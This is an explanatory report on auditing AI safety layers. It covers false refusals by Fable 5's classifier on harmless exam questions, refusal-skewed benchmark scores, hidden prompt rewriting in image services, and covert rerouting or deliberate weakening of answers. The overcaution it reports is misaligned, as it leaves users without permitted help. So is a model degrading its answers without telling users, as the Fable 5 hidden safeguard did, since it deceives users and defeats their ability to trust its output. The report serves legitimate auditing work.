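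Short prompts are cheap to test. Fable 5 and 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so 31,000 questions of 200 tokens, each with a 50-token answer, would cost about $140. But Fortuin and Fernandez's agent tasks cost $1.25 each on average, so 31,000 would cost nearly $39,000. Few outsiders can afford to measure rare false refusals in agents, even though agent users encounter them most often.

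### Exam questions sent to Fable 5

The clearest published example of a paired test is *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned report of a June 2026 test, published on a website under the handle seconds0. The test used the first 15 test questions in each of eight MMLU subjects. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 each received all 120 questions through Claude Code, with an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. Fable 5 blocked 43 of these harmless questions, and Opus 4.8 blocked none. A program sorted the outcomes by looking for Claude Code's usage-policy error, so no one had to judge whether a reply counted as a refusal.

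The blocks, 36% of the total, fell very unevenly across the subjects. The intervals below follow from the author's counts.

| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High school biology | 15 of 15 | 78% to 100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 45% to 92% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 32% to 84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 27% to 79% |
| High school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
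| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about how many phases can exist at equilibrium in a mixture of three components. The requested answer was a single letter, so the questions almost certainly triggered the classifier.

The author stresses that the classifier blocked high school biology more often than virology, but with 15 questions in each subject, this is weak evidence of a real difference. If both subjects had the same underlying block rate, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The gap between the biology, chemistry and medicine questions and all the others is far too large to be due to chance.

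All 15 computer security questions tested textbook knowledge, but the classifier seems to react to practical work, so the result shouldn't reassure programmers. In Fortuin and Fernandez's test, Fable 5 refused four requests for defensive security reviews, including one to check a small web application for vulnerabilities before its release.

The overall block rate of 36% depends on which subjects the author chose, so it doesn't estimate how often users are blocked. If high school biology, college chemistry and college medicine each made up 1% of a chat service's questions, and the other 97% resembled the four subjects with no blocks, the same results would imply an overall rate of about 2%. Even that is uncertain, because finding no blocks in 60 questions is consistent with a rate of up to 5%, which would put the total near 7%.

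The author also warns that the figures apply only to the time of the test, and Anthropic has since retrained the biology classifier. By September 2026, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* listed biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. Anthropic now charges customers for blocks in those categories, even when they come before any output. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity blocks at that stage, which suggests that false positives are still more common there. The author published the questions and scripts, so anyone could repeat the test on the current classifier for about a dollar.

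### What safeguards do to capability scores

Testers who only want to measure a model's capability run into the same blocks. They can let a fallback model answer the blocked questions, count them as failures, or leave them out, and each choice produces a different score.

In *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the independent testing company Vals AI gives Fable 5 a score of 93.18% on the GPQA Diamond science questions at maximum effort. This is a joint score for two models, because Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score drops to 55.56% when refusals count as failures.

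An outsider can also use the two numbers to estimate how many questions the classifier flagged. Fable answered 55.56% of the questions correctly by itself, so at most about 44% went to Opus. Correct answers from Opus account for the other 37.62 points, so at least about 38% did. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change in scoring moved Fable 5 only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because the index contains few questions of that kind. A user who looked only at the index would not learn that about four in ten graduate science questions went to Opus.

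For the next model, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports the number of tasks on which a fallback model helped, so readers can work out the results for each group of tasks.

| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 alone | With fallback help |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 211 of 244 passed (86%) | 16 of 23 passed (70%) |
| SRE Bench | 28 of 67 passed (42%) | 32 of 195 passed (16%) |

On SRE Bench, fallback models helped with three quarters of the tasks. The score is 22.90% with their help and 10.69% if those tasks count as failures, and neither is a very good measure of Fable 5.1 itself. Its 42% score on the tasks it did alone may overstate its ability, because the classifier determined which tasks remained and may have removed the hardest ones.

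Comparing models on the same untouched tasks avoids some of that problem. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is a benchmark of more than 1,000 long professional tasks from 55 fields, built with over 250 industry experts. Its evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, which handed flagged work to Opus 4.8 partway through a task. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, while GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of the same tasks. On tasks where Opus stepped in, the pass rate was 17.6%. The fallbacks thus widened Fable 5's gap with GPT-5.5 from one point to two, giving composite rates of 22.0% and 24.0%.

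These figures don't quite fit together. The weighted average of 22.8% and 17.6% is 22.0% only if Opus stepped in on about 15% of tasks, but the evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35%. The two percentages probably measure different things. A benchmark that publishes split results should also publish the number of tasks in each part.

Leaving out refused tasks can change which model comes first. Fortuin and Fernandez, of the coding-tools company Tessl, gave about 940 tasks to both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 completed every task, while Fable 5 refused 26. On the 917 tasks both models finished, Fable 5 scored 92.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0. If the 26 refusals counted as zeros, Fable 5's average would fall to about 90.3. Opus 4.8 would then be ahead, assuming it did about as well on those 26 tasks as on the rest.

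A tester who doesn't log refusals may not notice any of this. In Inspect, a refused task normally goes on to scoring and gets a zero, which looks the same as a real failure. UK AISI has added a setting that raises an error instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) logged the handovers when it tested Fable 5 before launch, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. It found them on about 8% of the tasks in its index and 9% of those in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. It published these shares next to the blended scores, so readers can at least see how often Opus took over.

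An outsider can also measure a classifier's effect by running a benchmark before and after the classifier changes. *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, by the company Mercor, makes this comparison for Fable 5, which returned in July with a new cybersecurity classifier. The model's score on APEX-SWE, a set of software engineering tasks, fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from debugging tasks that use the kind of records live systems produce, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score on integration tasks fell by only two points.

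Mercor's other benchmark, on professional services, served as an unplanned control. Fable 5 solved 246 of its 480 tasks in June and 243 after the return. A general decline in the model would probably have lowered that score too, so the new classifier is the most likely cause of the drop in debugging. A count of the tasks that Opus answered would have strengthened this conclusion.

### What can throw off the measurements

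Like the public over-refusal sets, exam questions leave out the files, long conversations and search results that the checks also read, so they can understate the over-refusal rate in daily use. An auditor could get closer to real use by asking volunteers to donate harmless conversations, but must protect any personal details in them.

Providers retune their classifiers, often without notice, and an update may reach some platforms before others, so every test result needs a date and the name of the platform. Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier on August 6, 2026 in its own apps and API, with the versions on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow. Until those were updated, two customers could use the same model name on the same day and get different classifiers.

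An audit can change the behavior it is measuring. According to OpenAI, an account that has recently sent many risky-looking requests may temporarily get extra checks on every request to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, whatever the subject. These checks can carry over from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to ChatGPT. So if an auditor sends 500 borderline biology questions on Monday, the false-positive rate they measure for poetry on Tuesday may be higher than an ordinary user's.

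Random ordering spreads this effect across subjects but doesn't remove it. A better safeguard is to send the same small set of bland prompts at the start, in the middle and at the end of the audit. If the later rounds bring more blocks or slower answers, the account's standing has probably changed, or the provider has adjusted the system. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, which covers the company's audits of chatbots for false claims, lists other things that can alter an answer, including subscription tier, location, language and earlier conversations.

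Auditors also risk losing their access. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organization that repeatedly sends high-risk requests first receives an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually past seven days, the organization loses access to GPT-5. For cybersecurity requests, OpenAI may suspend the whole organization. If the organization attaches an identifier to each user's requests, the suspension may affect only the user responsible. A university that audits the service through its main account without these identifiers could cut off its own researchers.

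Contract terms restrict testing too. Anthropic's commercial terms limit the use of its models to develop competing ones, so measuring false positives in that category means writing prompts close to what the terms forbid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains a private set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic keeps Fable prompts and answers for 30 days.

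All of these methods assume that the provider handles an auditor's prompts like anyone else's, which the auditor can't verify with prompts alone.

### Fewer queries, more auditors

The simplest way to save queries is to concentrate them on subjects where flags are likely. Suppose biology makes up 1% of a service's harmless prompts. An auditor sends 1,500 biology prompts and gets 60 flags, a rate of 4%, then sends 7,000 prompts on other subjects and gets none. Biology contributes between 0.03 and 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate, and everything else contributes at most about 0.04. The overall rate is therefore roughly between 0.03% and 0.09%. This estimate is about as precise as one from 31,000 random prompts, but it takes little more than a quarter as many queries. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the subjects with no flags, and only more prompts on those subjects can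 reduce it.

Adaptive methods like that of Hartmann and colleagues can reduce the number of queries further, but they save most when the auditor wants a precise estimate of a large gap between groups. On the hate-speech classifier, the method's saving fell from 41-fold at a margin of error of 0.02 to less than sixfold at 0.05 (80 queries instead of 452). On the biographies, where the gap was small, the method used 148 queries instead of 212 at the looser margin. It also chose its queries from pools of around 50,000 texts already labeled with group and correct answer. An auditor who has to produce those labels will spend far more on them than on queries.

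A language model can plan the queries itself, but its findings need checking. Liu and Yang gave GPT-6 Astra access only to the predictions of their medical models, some of which had a planted flaw, such as a risk factor that worked backward. It found the planted flaw in 96% of runs. It also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 reports that a program could check failed a test set in advance. Most of the rejected reports described real but small irregularities, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. A purpose-written script, whose writers knew which kinds of flaw to look for, found every planted flaw.

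Auditors of screening layers could borrow the technique of planting a flaw. Before testing a live service, they could put a filter with a known bias in front of an open model and see whether their method finds it. Without such a trial, an audit that finds no bias may only show that the method was too weak.

Several auditors can also pool their queries. Thirty-one groups that each send 1,000 harmless prompts reach the 31,000 needed for a 0.05% rate, and each account sends few enough borderline prompts that it is less likely to attract extra checks. Hospitals and employers often hold the most realistic prompts but can't share them. They can share counts instead, as Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, propose. For each of two groups of people, an auditor reports how many prompts it sent and how many the system flagged. The gap is then

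(all flags in group A / all prompts in group A) − (all flags in group B / all prompts in group B)

The auditors have to add up their counts before calculating flag rates. Suppose one auditor finds 10 flags in 1,000 prompts from group A and 1 flag in 10 prompts from group B, a gap (A's rate minus B's) of −9 percentage points. Another finds 10 flags in 1,000 prompts from each group, a gap of zero. The average of the two gaps is −4.5 points, but the combined counts give a gap of about −0.1 points, because the 10-prompt sample no longer has as much weight as the 1,000-prompt sample from group B.

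When participants share only counts, cheating is easy. A participant who secretly works for the provider can invent numbers, and nobody can check them against the prompts. In a simulation by Biswas and colleagues with 20 honest auditors, the true gap was about 23 percentage points. Two dishonest participants were enough to make the system look fair, and a third reversed the apparent gap.

The defense divides the audit into rounds with a fixed number of queries each. An honest auditor draws from the same set of prompts every round, so its counts stay fairly steady, while a dishonest auditor has to keep adjusting its numbers to cancel out the honest ones. Each auditor gives less weight to participants whose reports are inconsistent with those they gave in earlier rounds. Even when 49% of the participants were dishonest, the method never passed a moderately or very unfair system as fair. Systems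 close to the limit of fairness were the hardest to judge.

The defense assumes that someone has approved every participant and that the dishonest ones don't coordinate, but a provider that placed several people in an audit would surely coordinate them. With 23% of participants dishonest, the estimate was still off by 2 to 5 percentage points. That is accurate enough to show that a filter blocks one dialect far more than another, but not to measure a 0.05% flag rate, because the error is at least 40 times as large as the rate itself.

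## How does prompt rewriting change what users get?

An auditor can count the requests that a screening layer blocks, but rewriting is harder to detect because the output looks ordinary and often nothing shows that the prompt was changed. To measure the effect of rewriting, an auditor has to estimate what the user would have received without it.

Services rewrite prompts mainly to add detail. People tend to type a few words, but image models do better with long descriptions, partly because developers often train them on long captions. Rewriting can also enforce a policy. According to OpenAI's safety document for DALL-E 3, an image model from 2023, ChatGPT's rewriting also removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms. A rewriter can also specify the race or gender of people the user left undescribed, so that requests for a doctor don't always return the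 same kind of person.

### From the user's words to the image

In the simplest design, a language model rewrites the user's prompt following the provider's instructions for improving it, and the image model receives only the new version. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* gives an example for Imagen, a family of Google image models. The user asks for two pictures of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, painted in the style of Van Gogh. The rewriter turns this 18-word prompt into a separate prompt for each picture, one of 129 words and one of 141. Both add a white shirt, a bow tie and a background of blue, green and yellow, but one specifies a tuxedo and the other a suit with a black jacket.

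A rewriter may also resolve ambiguities that the user didn't notice. In an example from OpenAI, the user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The rewritten prompt puts the scarf on the otter and asks for a "warm, heartwarming style". A user who pictured the cat in the scarf, or who wanted a realistic photograph, is less likely to get that image.

Some newer systems change the request without writing a new sentence at all. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, describe open image models in which a language model reads the prompt and passes its internal numbers straight to the image generator:

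e = f(u; s)

image = g(e, ε)

Here u is the user's prompt, s is a standing instruction from the developer (a system prompt), f is the language model and e is the list of numbers it produces. The generator g turns e into a picture, and ε is the random noise that makes each picture different. Changing s changes the picture even when u stays the same, and the service produces no rewritten text that it could disclose.

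Google's Gemini 3 image models work through a request in a reasoning step and may generate up to two trial images before the final one. According to Google's *Nano Banana image generation*, developers can't turn this step off in the API, but they can read the reasoning.

### DALL-E 3 and Gemini

DALL-E 3's API sent every prompt to GPT-4 for rewriting by default. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, tried to turn this off for an experiment by putting a hidden message in front of each prompt, telling GPT-4 to leave it unchanged. GPT-4 still rewrote some prompts, but less often and less heavily. OpenAI retired DALL-E 3 in May 2026.

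In February 2024, Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people after users shared historically inaccurate images, including racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Google explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. It also said the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Google didn't publish the instructions involved, so outsiders couldn't work out how much of the problem came from rewriting and how much from training. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024), a review of 36 papers, cites the episode as a clear example of a failed attempt to reduce bias.

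### What current services reveal

OpenAI's *Image generation* describes the two ways developers can now use the same image models. Through the Responses API, a main language model such as GPT-6 Astra handles the conversation and calls the image model when it needs a picture. The main model automatically revises the prompt, and the response includes the revised text. Through the Image API, a developer calls the image model directly, and OpenAI's *Images* notes that current models don't return a revised prompt. The service could still be rewriting prompts without returning the new text.

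| Service | Does it return the rewritten text? | Can the developer switch rewriting off? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Responses API | Yes | No switch listed |
| OpenAI, Image API | No | No switch listed |
| Google Imagen 3 and 4 | Only if the original has fewer than 30 words | Yes |
| Google Veo 2 (video) | Only if the original has fewer than 30 words | Yes |
| Google Gemini 3 image models | Shows the reasoning instead | No, for the reasoning step |
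| Venice | Yes, if it applied a rewrite | Yes, on each request |

Because of its 30-word limit, Google doesn't show the rewritten text for long prompts, which contain the most details for a rewriter to get wrong. An auditor can still compare the pictures a long prompt produces with the rewriter on and off, but can't see which words changed.

Venice, a service that sells access to image models, omits the rewritten prompt from its response if the rewrite was skipped or failed. An auditor can therefore count how often the rewriting layer acted, much as they would measure how often a screening layer flags prompts.

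For video, the rewriter can add camera movements, a transcription and sound effects, according to Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter*. Google documents the off switch only for Veo 2. Runware and Vercel both offer the newer Veo 3.1 to developers, but Runware's *Veo 3.1* lists the rewriting as always active, while Vercel lists it as an optional setting. Both could be right if the setting exists but has no effect. An auditor could check by generating a few hundred videos with the setting on and off and comparing, for example, how often the camera moves.

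### Choosing what to measure

Rewriting can improve one aspect of a result and damage another, so an auditor needs separate measures for each.

Faithfulness means that the picture contains what the user asked for and nothing that contradicts it. Researchers often measure it with CLIP, a model that turns images and text into lists of numbers. If the prompt's numbers are similar to the picture's, that suggests a good match. The auditor has to compare the picture with the user's original prompt, because a picture of the otter in the scarf would match the rewritten prompt perfectly. GenEval, a benchmark of prompts that combine objects in particular ways, is a stricter check.

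Quality here means whether people like the picture. The simplest way to measure it is to show people one picture from the original prompt and one from the rewritten prompt, without saying which is which, and ask which they prefer.

Recording who is depicted requires labeling the people in the pictures. For *DebiasPI*, Bonna, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave human labelers a written guide with ten skin-tone swatches in three groups, nine categories of race and the option to mark a person's gender as unclear. Most researchers use software instead. Wan and colleagues warn that gender can't be read reliably from appearance, that current classifiers fail to represent transgender people, and that one widely used model mislabels complicated pictures, such as those with several people.

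Labeling mistakes usually shrink the measured effect. If software labels 95% of women and 95% of men correctly, a true gap of 15 points appears as 13.5 (15 × (0.95 + 0.95 − 1)). The distortion can be worse if rewriting also changes the image style, because the software may make more mistakes on cartoons than on photographs.

Auditors should calculate refusals as a share of prompts sent, not pictures returned. If a service refuses more often with rewriting off, the pictures it returns come from a selected subset of the prompts, and comparing them with the fuller set returned with rewriting on could mislead.

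### Three ways to measure the effect

An auditor's choice of method depends on what the service reveals.

| What the service offers | Test | What the result can establish |
|---|---|---|
| An off switch | Assign prompts at random to on or off | The rewriter's effect on this service's output, for these prompts |
| The rewritten text | Run the original and the rewritten prompt through an open model | What the rewriter changed, and what those changes do in the open model |
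| Neither | Compare many outputs with a reference | How far the whole service departs from the reference, but not why |

With an off switch, random assignment ensures that nothing but the switch differs systematically between the two groups. Suppose an auditor asks for "an engineer at work" 200 times with the rewriter off and 200 times with it on, in random order. Women appear in 20% of the first group and 35% of the second. The margin of error on the difference is

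1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 200 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 200) ≈ 0.086

Rewriting raised the share by 15 percentage points, and the true increase is probably between 6 and 24. That is enough to show that the rewriter has an effect, but not to estimate its size precisely. Narrowing the margin of error to plus or minus 5 points would take about 600 pictures in each group.

This calculation treats the pictures as independent, which is reasonable for a single prompt. If the auditor uses 20 prompts with 10 pictures each, pictures from the same prompt will resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, the correction that Liu and Yang used for repeated runs makes 200 pictures equivalent to only 54 independent ones. The margin grows to about 17 points, which is larger than the difference. Sending the same 20 prompts in both conditions recovers much of the lost precision, because the auditor can calculate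 the difference for each prompt and average the results.

The switch may also turn off only part of the rewriting. For example, a provider could let developers turn off the added detail but keep the safety edits. Some rewriting then continues in the "off" group, as it did in Jahani and colleagues' experiment, so the measured difference will usually understate the rewriter's full effect.

If the service returns the rewritten prompt, the auditor can compare it with the original and count the additions, such as new objects, a style, or a description of a person. This shows what the rewriter did, as long as the service returned the text it actually used. To find out how the changes affect pictures, the auditor can run both prompts through an open model, using the same random noise for each to reduce chance differences.

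The result shows how rewriting affects the open model, which may respond differently from the provider's model. A rewriter built for one image model may help another less. Some recent open models also have their own system prompt, so an auditor who leaves it in place tests two rewriting layers at once. With OpenAI, the auditor could send the original and rewritten prompts to the Image API, using the same image model as the Responses API. That is closer to the real service, but it works only if the Image API does not rewrite prompts itself.

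When a service offers neither, the auditor can only compare its output with a reference. Auditors usually label the people in pictures generated from many random starting points, then compare the share with each label to a reference fixed in advance, allowing for chance. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also follows this method. A gap could come from rewriting, the training pictures or the generator's settings. For example, the shares can shift with the guidance scale, which controls how closely the generator follows the prompt.

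The auditor also chooses the reference for comparison. If women hold 20% of the jobs in an occupation and appear in 35% of the pictures, they are overrepresented compared with the workforce but underrepresented compared with an equal split. The auditor has to say which reference they used and why.

### What experiments have found

The best evidence on faithfulness comes from Jahani and colleagues' preregistered experiment in December 2023. They showed each participant one of 15 target images and asked for prompts that would reproduce it as closely as possible. Participants had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts. Each was paid $4, and the top 20% earned an $8 bonus. The researchers randomly assigned them to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with rewriting mostly suppressed, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4's normal rewriting. Participants did not know that GPT-4 might change their prompts. The researchers generated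 ten images from each prompt and averaged their CLIP similarity to the target.

| Group | Average gain in similarity over DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, rewriting mostly suppressed | 0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3, normal rewriting | 0.0069 |

Rewriting removed 58% of the newer model's advantage. When the researchers read the rewritten prompts, they found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning. The first ten prompts from each of the 1,893 people in the final sample should have totaled 18,930, and the analysis used 18,560. Safety-filter blocks and technical faults therefore excluded only about 2% of prompts, too few to explain the result.

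The 95% interval that Jahani and colleagues give for the 58%, 40% to 76%, looks too narrow. Given the uncertainty in the two gains implied by their other published statistics, it would be closer to 20% to 95%. Rewriting still clearly hurt, but the size of the loss is much less certain than they report.

Having users copy a target image also puts a rewriter at a disadvantage, because any detail it adds may not match the target. Someone who asks for "a cozy cabin" has no exact picture in mind and might welcome the additions. The experiment is therefore good evidence about users with a specific goal, such as designers matching a client's brief, but weak evidence about everyone else.

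The experiment also shows how hidden rewriting might hurt users over time. People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer than people using DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the old DALL-E 2 prompts through DALL-E 3, they got only about half of the total improvement over DALL-E 2. The other half came from people learning what the new model could do and changing their prompts. Users whose prompts are rewritten can't easily tell which of their own words worked, although the experiment didn't test how much this slows learning.

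Park and colleagues compared the people depicted by eight open image models, four that use a language model to interpret the prompt and four that don't. They wrote 1,024 prompts, from plain ones like "A botanist" to long descriptions, and generated ten pictures from each. The four that use a language model followed prompts better but showed more demographic skew, measured as distance from an equal mix of groups. The models differ in many other ways, including size and training data, so this comparison alone can't establish that the language model caused the skew.

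Their stronger evidence comes from removing the system prompt. Without it, the numbers that reached the image generator for neutral prompts about occupations had weaker associations with gender and stayed about as close to the original prompt. Converted back into text, these numbers produced far fewer words about gender and other demographic traits. The people described in the text matched the people in the pictures 64% of the time. This supports a link between the text and the pictures only moderately, because unrelated labels would agree half the time for a trait with two evenly split values.

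Skew can also increase when the user supplies more information. Park and colleagues found that "A female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair, although the prompt mentions neither race nor hair. An audit that checks only gender would miss this skew in race and hair color.

Deliberate rewriting can reduce skew. Park and colleagues had the language model write a new system prompt for each request, told to vary only the traits that the user had left open. Skew fell at every level of prompt detail, and GenEval scores barely moved (from 0.877 to 0.874 on one model and from 0.785 to 0.784 on another). *KG-FairDiff* (2026), which uses a language model and retrieved background knowledge to rewrite prompts, also reduced bias with almost no change in how well the pictures matched the request. Replacing the component that retrieves this knowledge nearly doubled the reduction in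 one of its bias measures. A provider could make a similar replacement without notice, so measurements of a rewriter need dates, as measurements of a classifier do.

Correcting an image model's bias in one trait may affect other traits. Bonna and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 to illustrate 200 invented news headlines about career success. Without added instructions, it tended to show young men. For a headline about a school janitor who became a superintendent, it drew the janitor as Black and the superintendent as white. When the researchers asked for a balance of races, the balance of genders also improved, but the range of skin tones narrowed. An auditor should therefore plan to measure several traits, including ones the rewriter doesn't target.

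### Instructions added in text services

Researchers have measured the effects of rewriting less thoroughly in text services than in image services. In one clean comparison, Röttger and colleagues ran Llama 2 on XSTest with and without Meta's default system prompt. The model refused 38% of harmless prompts with the system prompt and less than half that share without it, so Meta's few paragraphs about safety caused more refusals on this test than the model's training did.

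Added instructions often come with other changes. The two agent programs in which LatchBio found such different refusal rates for Fable 5.1 also gave the model different tools, so the difference in refusals can't be attributed to instructions alone.

An auditor can test how a developer's own instructions change answers by sending the same questions through the API with and without them. In a consumer app, users can't remove the provider's instructions. Comparing the app with the API doesn't isolate the effect of those instructions, because memory, search and even the model may also differ. Providers could also add instructions that secretly make answers worse, and they would have no reason to disclose them.

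Jahani and colleagues cite research in which automatic prompt improvement made clinical notes more consistent, but people still had to revise them. Whether prompt improvement saves time depends on how much revision the notes needed without it, so consistency alone is not a good measure of a text rewriter.

### Better pictures or altered requests

The main argument for rewriting is that it helps with short prompts. Most people don't know how to describe lighting or composition, and a service that does it for them probably produces pictures they like better. Google warns that switching off its rewriter may reduce image quality and make the image match the user's prompt less closely. That is plausible, since a model trained on long captions may handle a four-word request badly. But Google and OpenAI give no figure for the gain in their documentation. Google could easily measure it by randomly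 switching off the rewriter for some short requests and asking people which pictures they prefer.

Jahani and colleagues' experiment shows that the objection that rewriting alters intent is justified when the user knows exactly what the picture should look like. An off switch mostly resolves this problem for developers, but it does little for people using an app, who may not know that their prompts are being rewritten.

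Hidden policy is a harder problem because switching the rewriter off doesn't produce a neutral result. Without instructions about diversity, DALL-E 3 mostly drew young men, a skew that came from its training data. A provider has to choose between the rewriter's skew and the training data's, or try to correct them, and the user should be able to see which choice it made. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) offers a way to make that choice visible. The user sets a target for who should appear, a language model rewrites prompts to reach it, and the system logs where its demographic figures came from. Across four image models, the method brought the results closer to an even split. Anyone can then compare the pictures with the target and argue about the target itself.

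Even a stated target, such as varying only the traits that the user left open, needs exceptions, because context can restrict a trait that the prompt doesn't mention. "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't specify race, but the setting limits it. Gemini's failure in 2024 came from missing this kind of restriction. An audit that tested only neutral prompts such as "an engineer" would have rated Gemini's rewriting as balanced. Testers can catch the problem by including prompts in which history or the setting implies who should appear.

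Providers can easily return the rewritten text, which would show most of these errors to the people best placed to notice them. Showing it could help some users learn to evade the safety edits, but a provider could keep those edits mandatory while making the added detail visible and optional. Today, providers usually send the text to the developer, who decides whether the user sees it.

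## Can hidden rerouting or weakening be detected from outside?

When a service returns a refusal code or a rewritten prompt, an auditor can count how often a layer acted. Some services have instead switched models or planned to make answers worse without showing the user any sign of it. Between September 2025 and June 2026, ChatGPT users noticed one such change in their answers, a programmer found another model's name in a log, and a reader found a hidden safeguard described in a company's safety document. None of these discoveries began with the statistical tests that researchers have built to detect such changes.

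### ChatGPT's safety router

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router in ChatGPT that moved some messages to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that conversations on sensitive or emotional topics might switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5 (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but it didn't announce the switch.

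OpenAI had described rerouting earlier that month as a safeguard for people in acute distress. According to The Decoder, Turley's statement extended it to any sensitive or emotional conversation. Users had traced some of their answers to a model labeled "gpt-5-chat-safety". One of them, Lex, reported in a technical review that harmless emotional or personal prompts often went to that model too, as did questions about ChatGPT's persona or awareness. Critics called the practice patronizing and said it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone.

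Asking ChatGPT which model is active is a weak check. The router decides message by message, so it may send the question to a different model from the one that wrote the suspicious answer. If Lex was right that questions about the model's persona can trigger a switch, asking could itself cause one. Turley's statement explained the design but included no promise of an on-screen notice.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the response log

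GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model for such work. When the rerouting began to affect programmers in February 2026, Codex did not yet notify them of the switch.

In the Hacker News thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a Codex subscriber reported that the tool became much slower and felt different during a day's work on February 12. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was listed as the model in the record of a completed response. A later commenter reported that the switch had returned even after they verified their identity with OpenAI.

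Slowness happened to be a correct clue in this case, but it was not a reliable one. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user had complained that the new model itself seemed about three times slower than its predecessor, so a user who judged by speed alone could have suspected rerouting when there was none. The model name in the log was much better evidence, and any user could have checked it.

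OpenAI added a notice to a test version of the command-line tool and promised one in every Codex product within days. It directed affected users to an identity check that would restore their access and asked them to report mistaken rerouting. OpenAI wrote only that it expected a very small portion of traffic to be affected. The page gives no count of users whom the classifiers wrongly rerouted, so readers can't calculate a false-positive rate from it.

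OpenAI also planned to replace most of its checks on whole accounts with checks on single requests. This is fairer, because a programmer who sets off the classifier once keeps the better model for everything else. But if OpenAI stopped naming the model that answered, the rerouting would also be harder to detect, because a programmer is much less likely to notice a weaker model on one request in fifty than on every request for a whole afternoon.

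### Fable 5's invisible safeguard

The 319-page system card that Anthropic published with Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 described a safeguard against requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, credited Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage. Anthropic wrote that users would not see this safeguard act and that Fable would not hand the request to another model. The safeguard would limit Fable's effectiveness through methods such as these:

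- Prompt modification is a rewriting layer whose purpose is to make the answer less useful.
- Steering vectors are lists of numbers that the service adds to the model's activations to push its behavior in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, which a service can apply to selected requests.

Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

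The company said it restricted the requests because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the developers it worried about most were also the most willing to break those terms. The company said it hid the safeguard to limit false positives and release Fable sooner.

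Critics mostly objected to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling the user is misaligned by definition. He accepted Anthropic's right to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology and saw its treatment of those topics as consistent, but the hidden filter looked to him like a way to protect the company's market position. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the policy "shockingly hostile and a terrible look", according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*.

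Others objected to the restriction itself. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quoted Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research. If the danger is the overall pace of AI development, it makes little sense to slow only the company's rivals. Anthropic would have to answer that its own safeguards are better, and its rivals have no reason to accept that. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, objected that the restriction would also hamper researchers who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

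Hiding the safeguard also created a problem for users whose requests it never affected. Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust the model in his own field. Anyone who got a poor answer from Fable about training a model had to wonder whether the cause was an ordinary mistake or the safeguard. They could not rely on the 0.03% estimate, because no outsider could check it.

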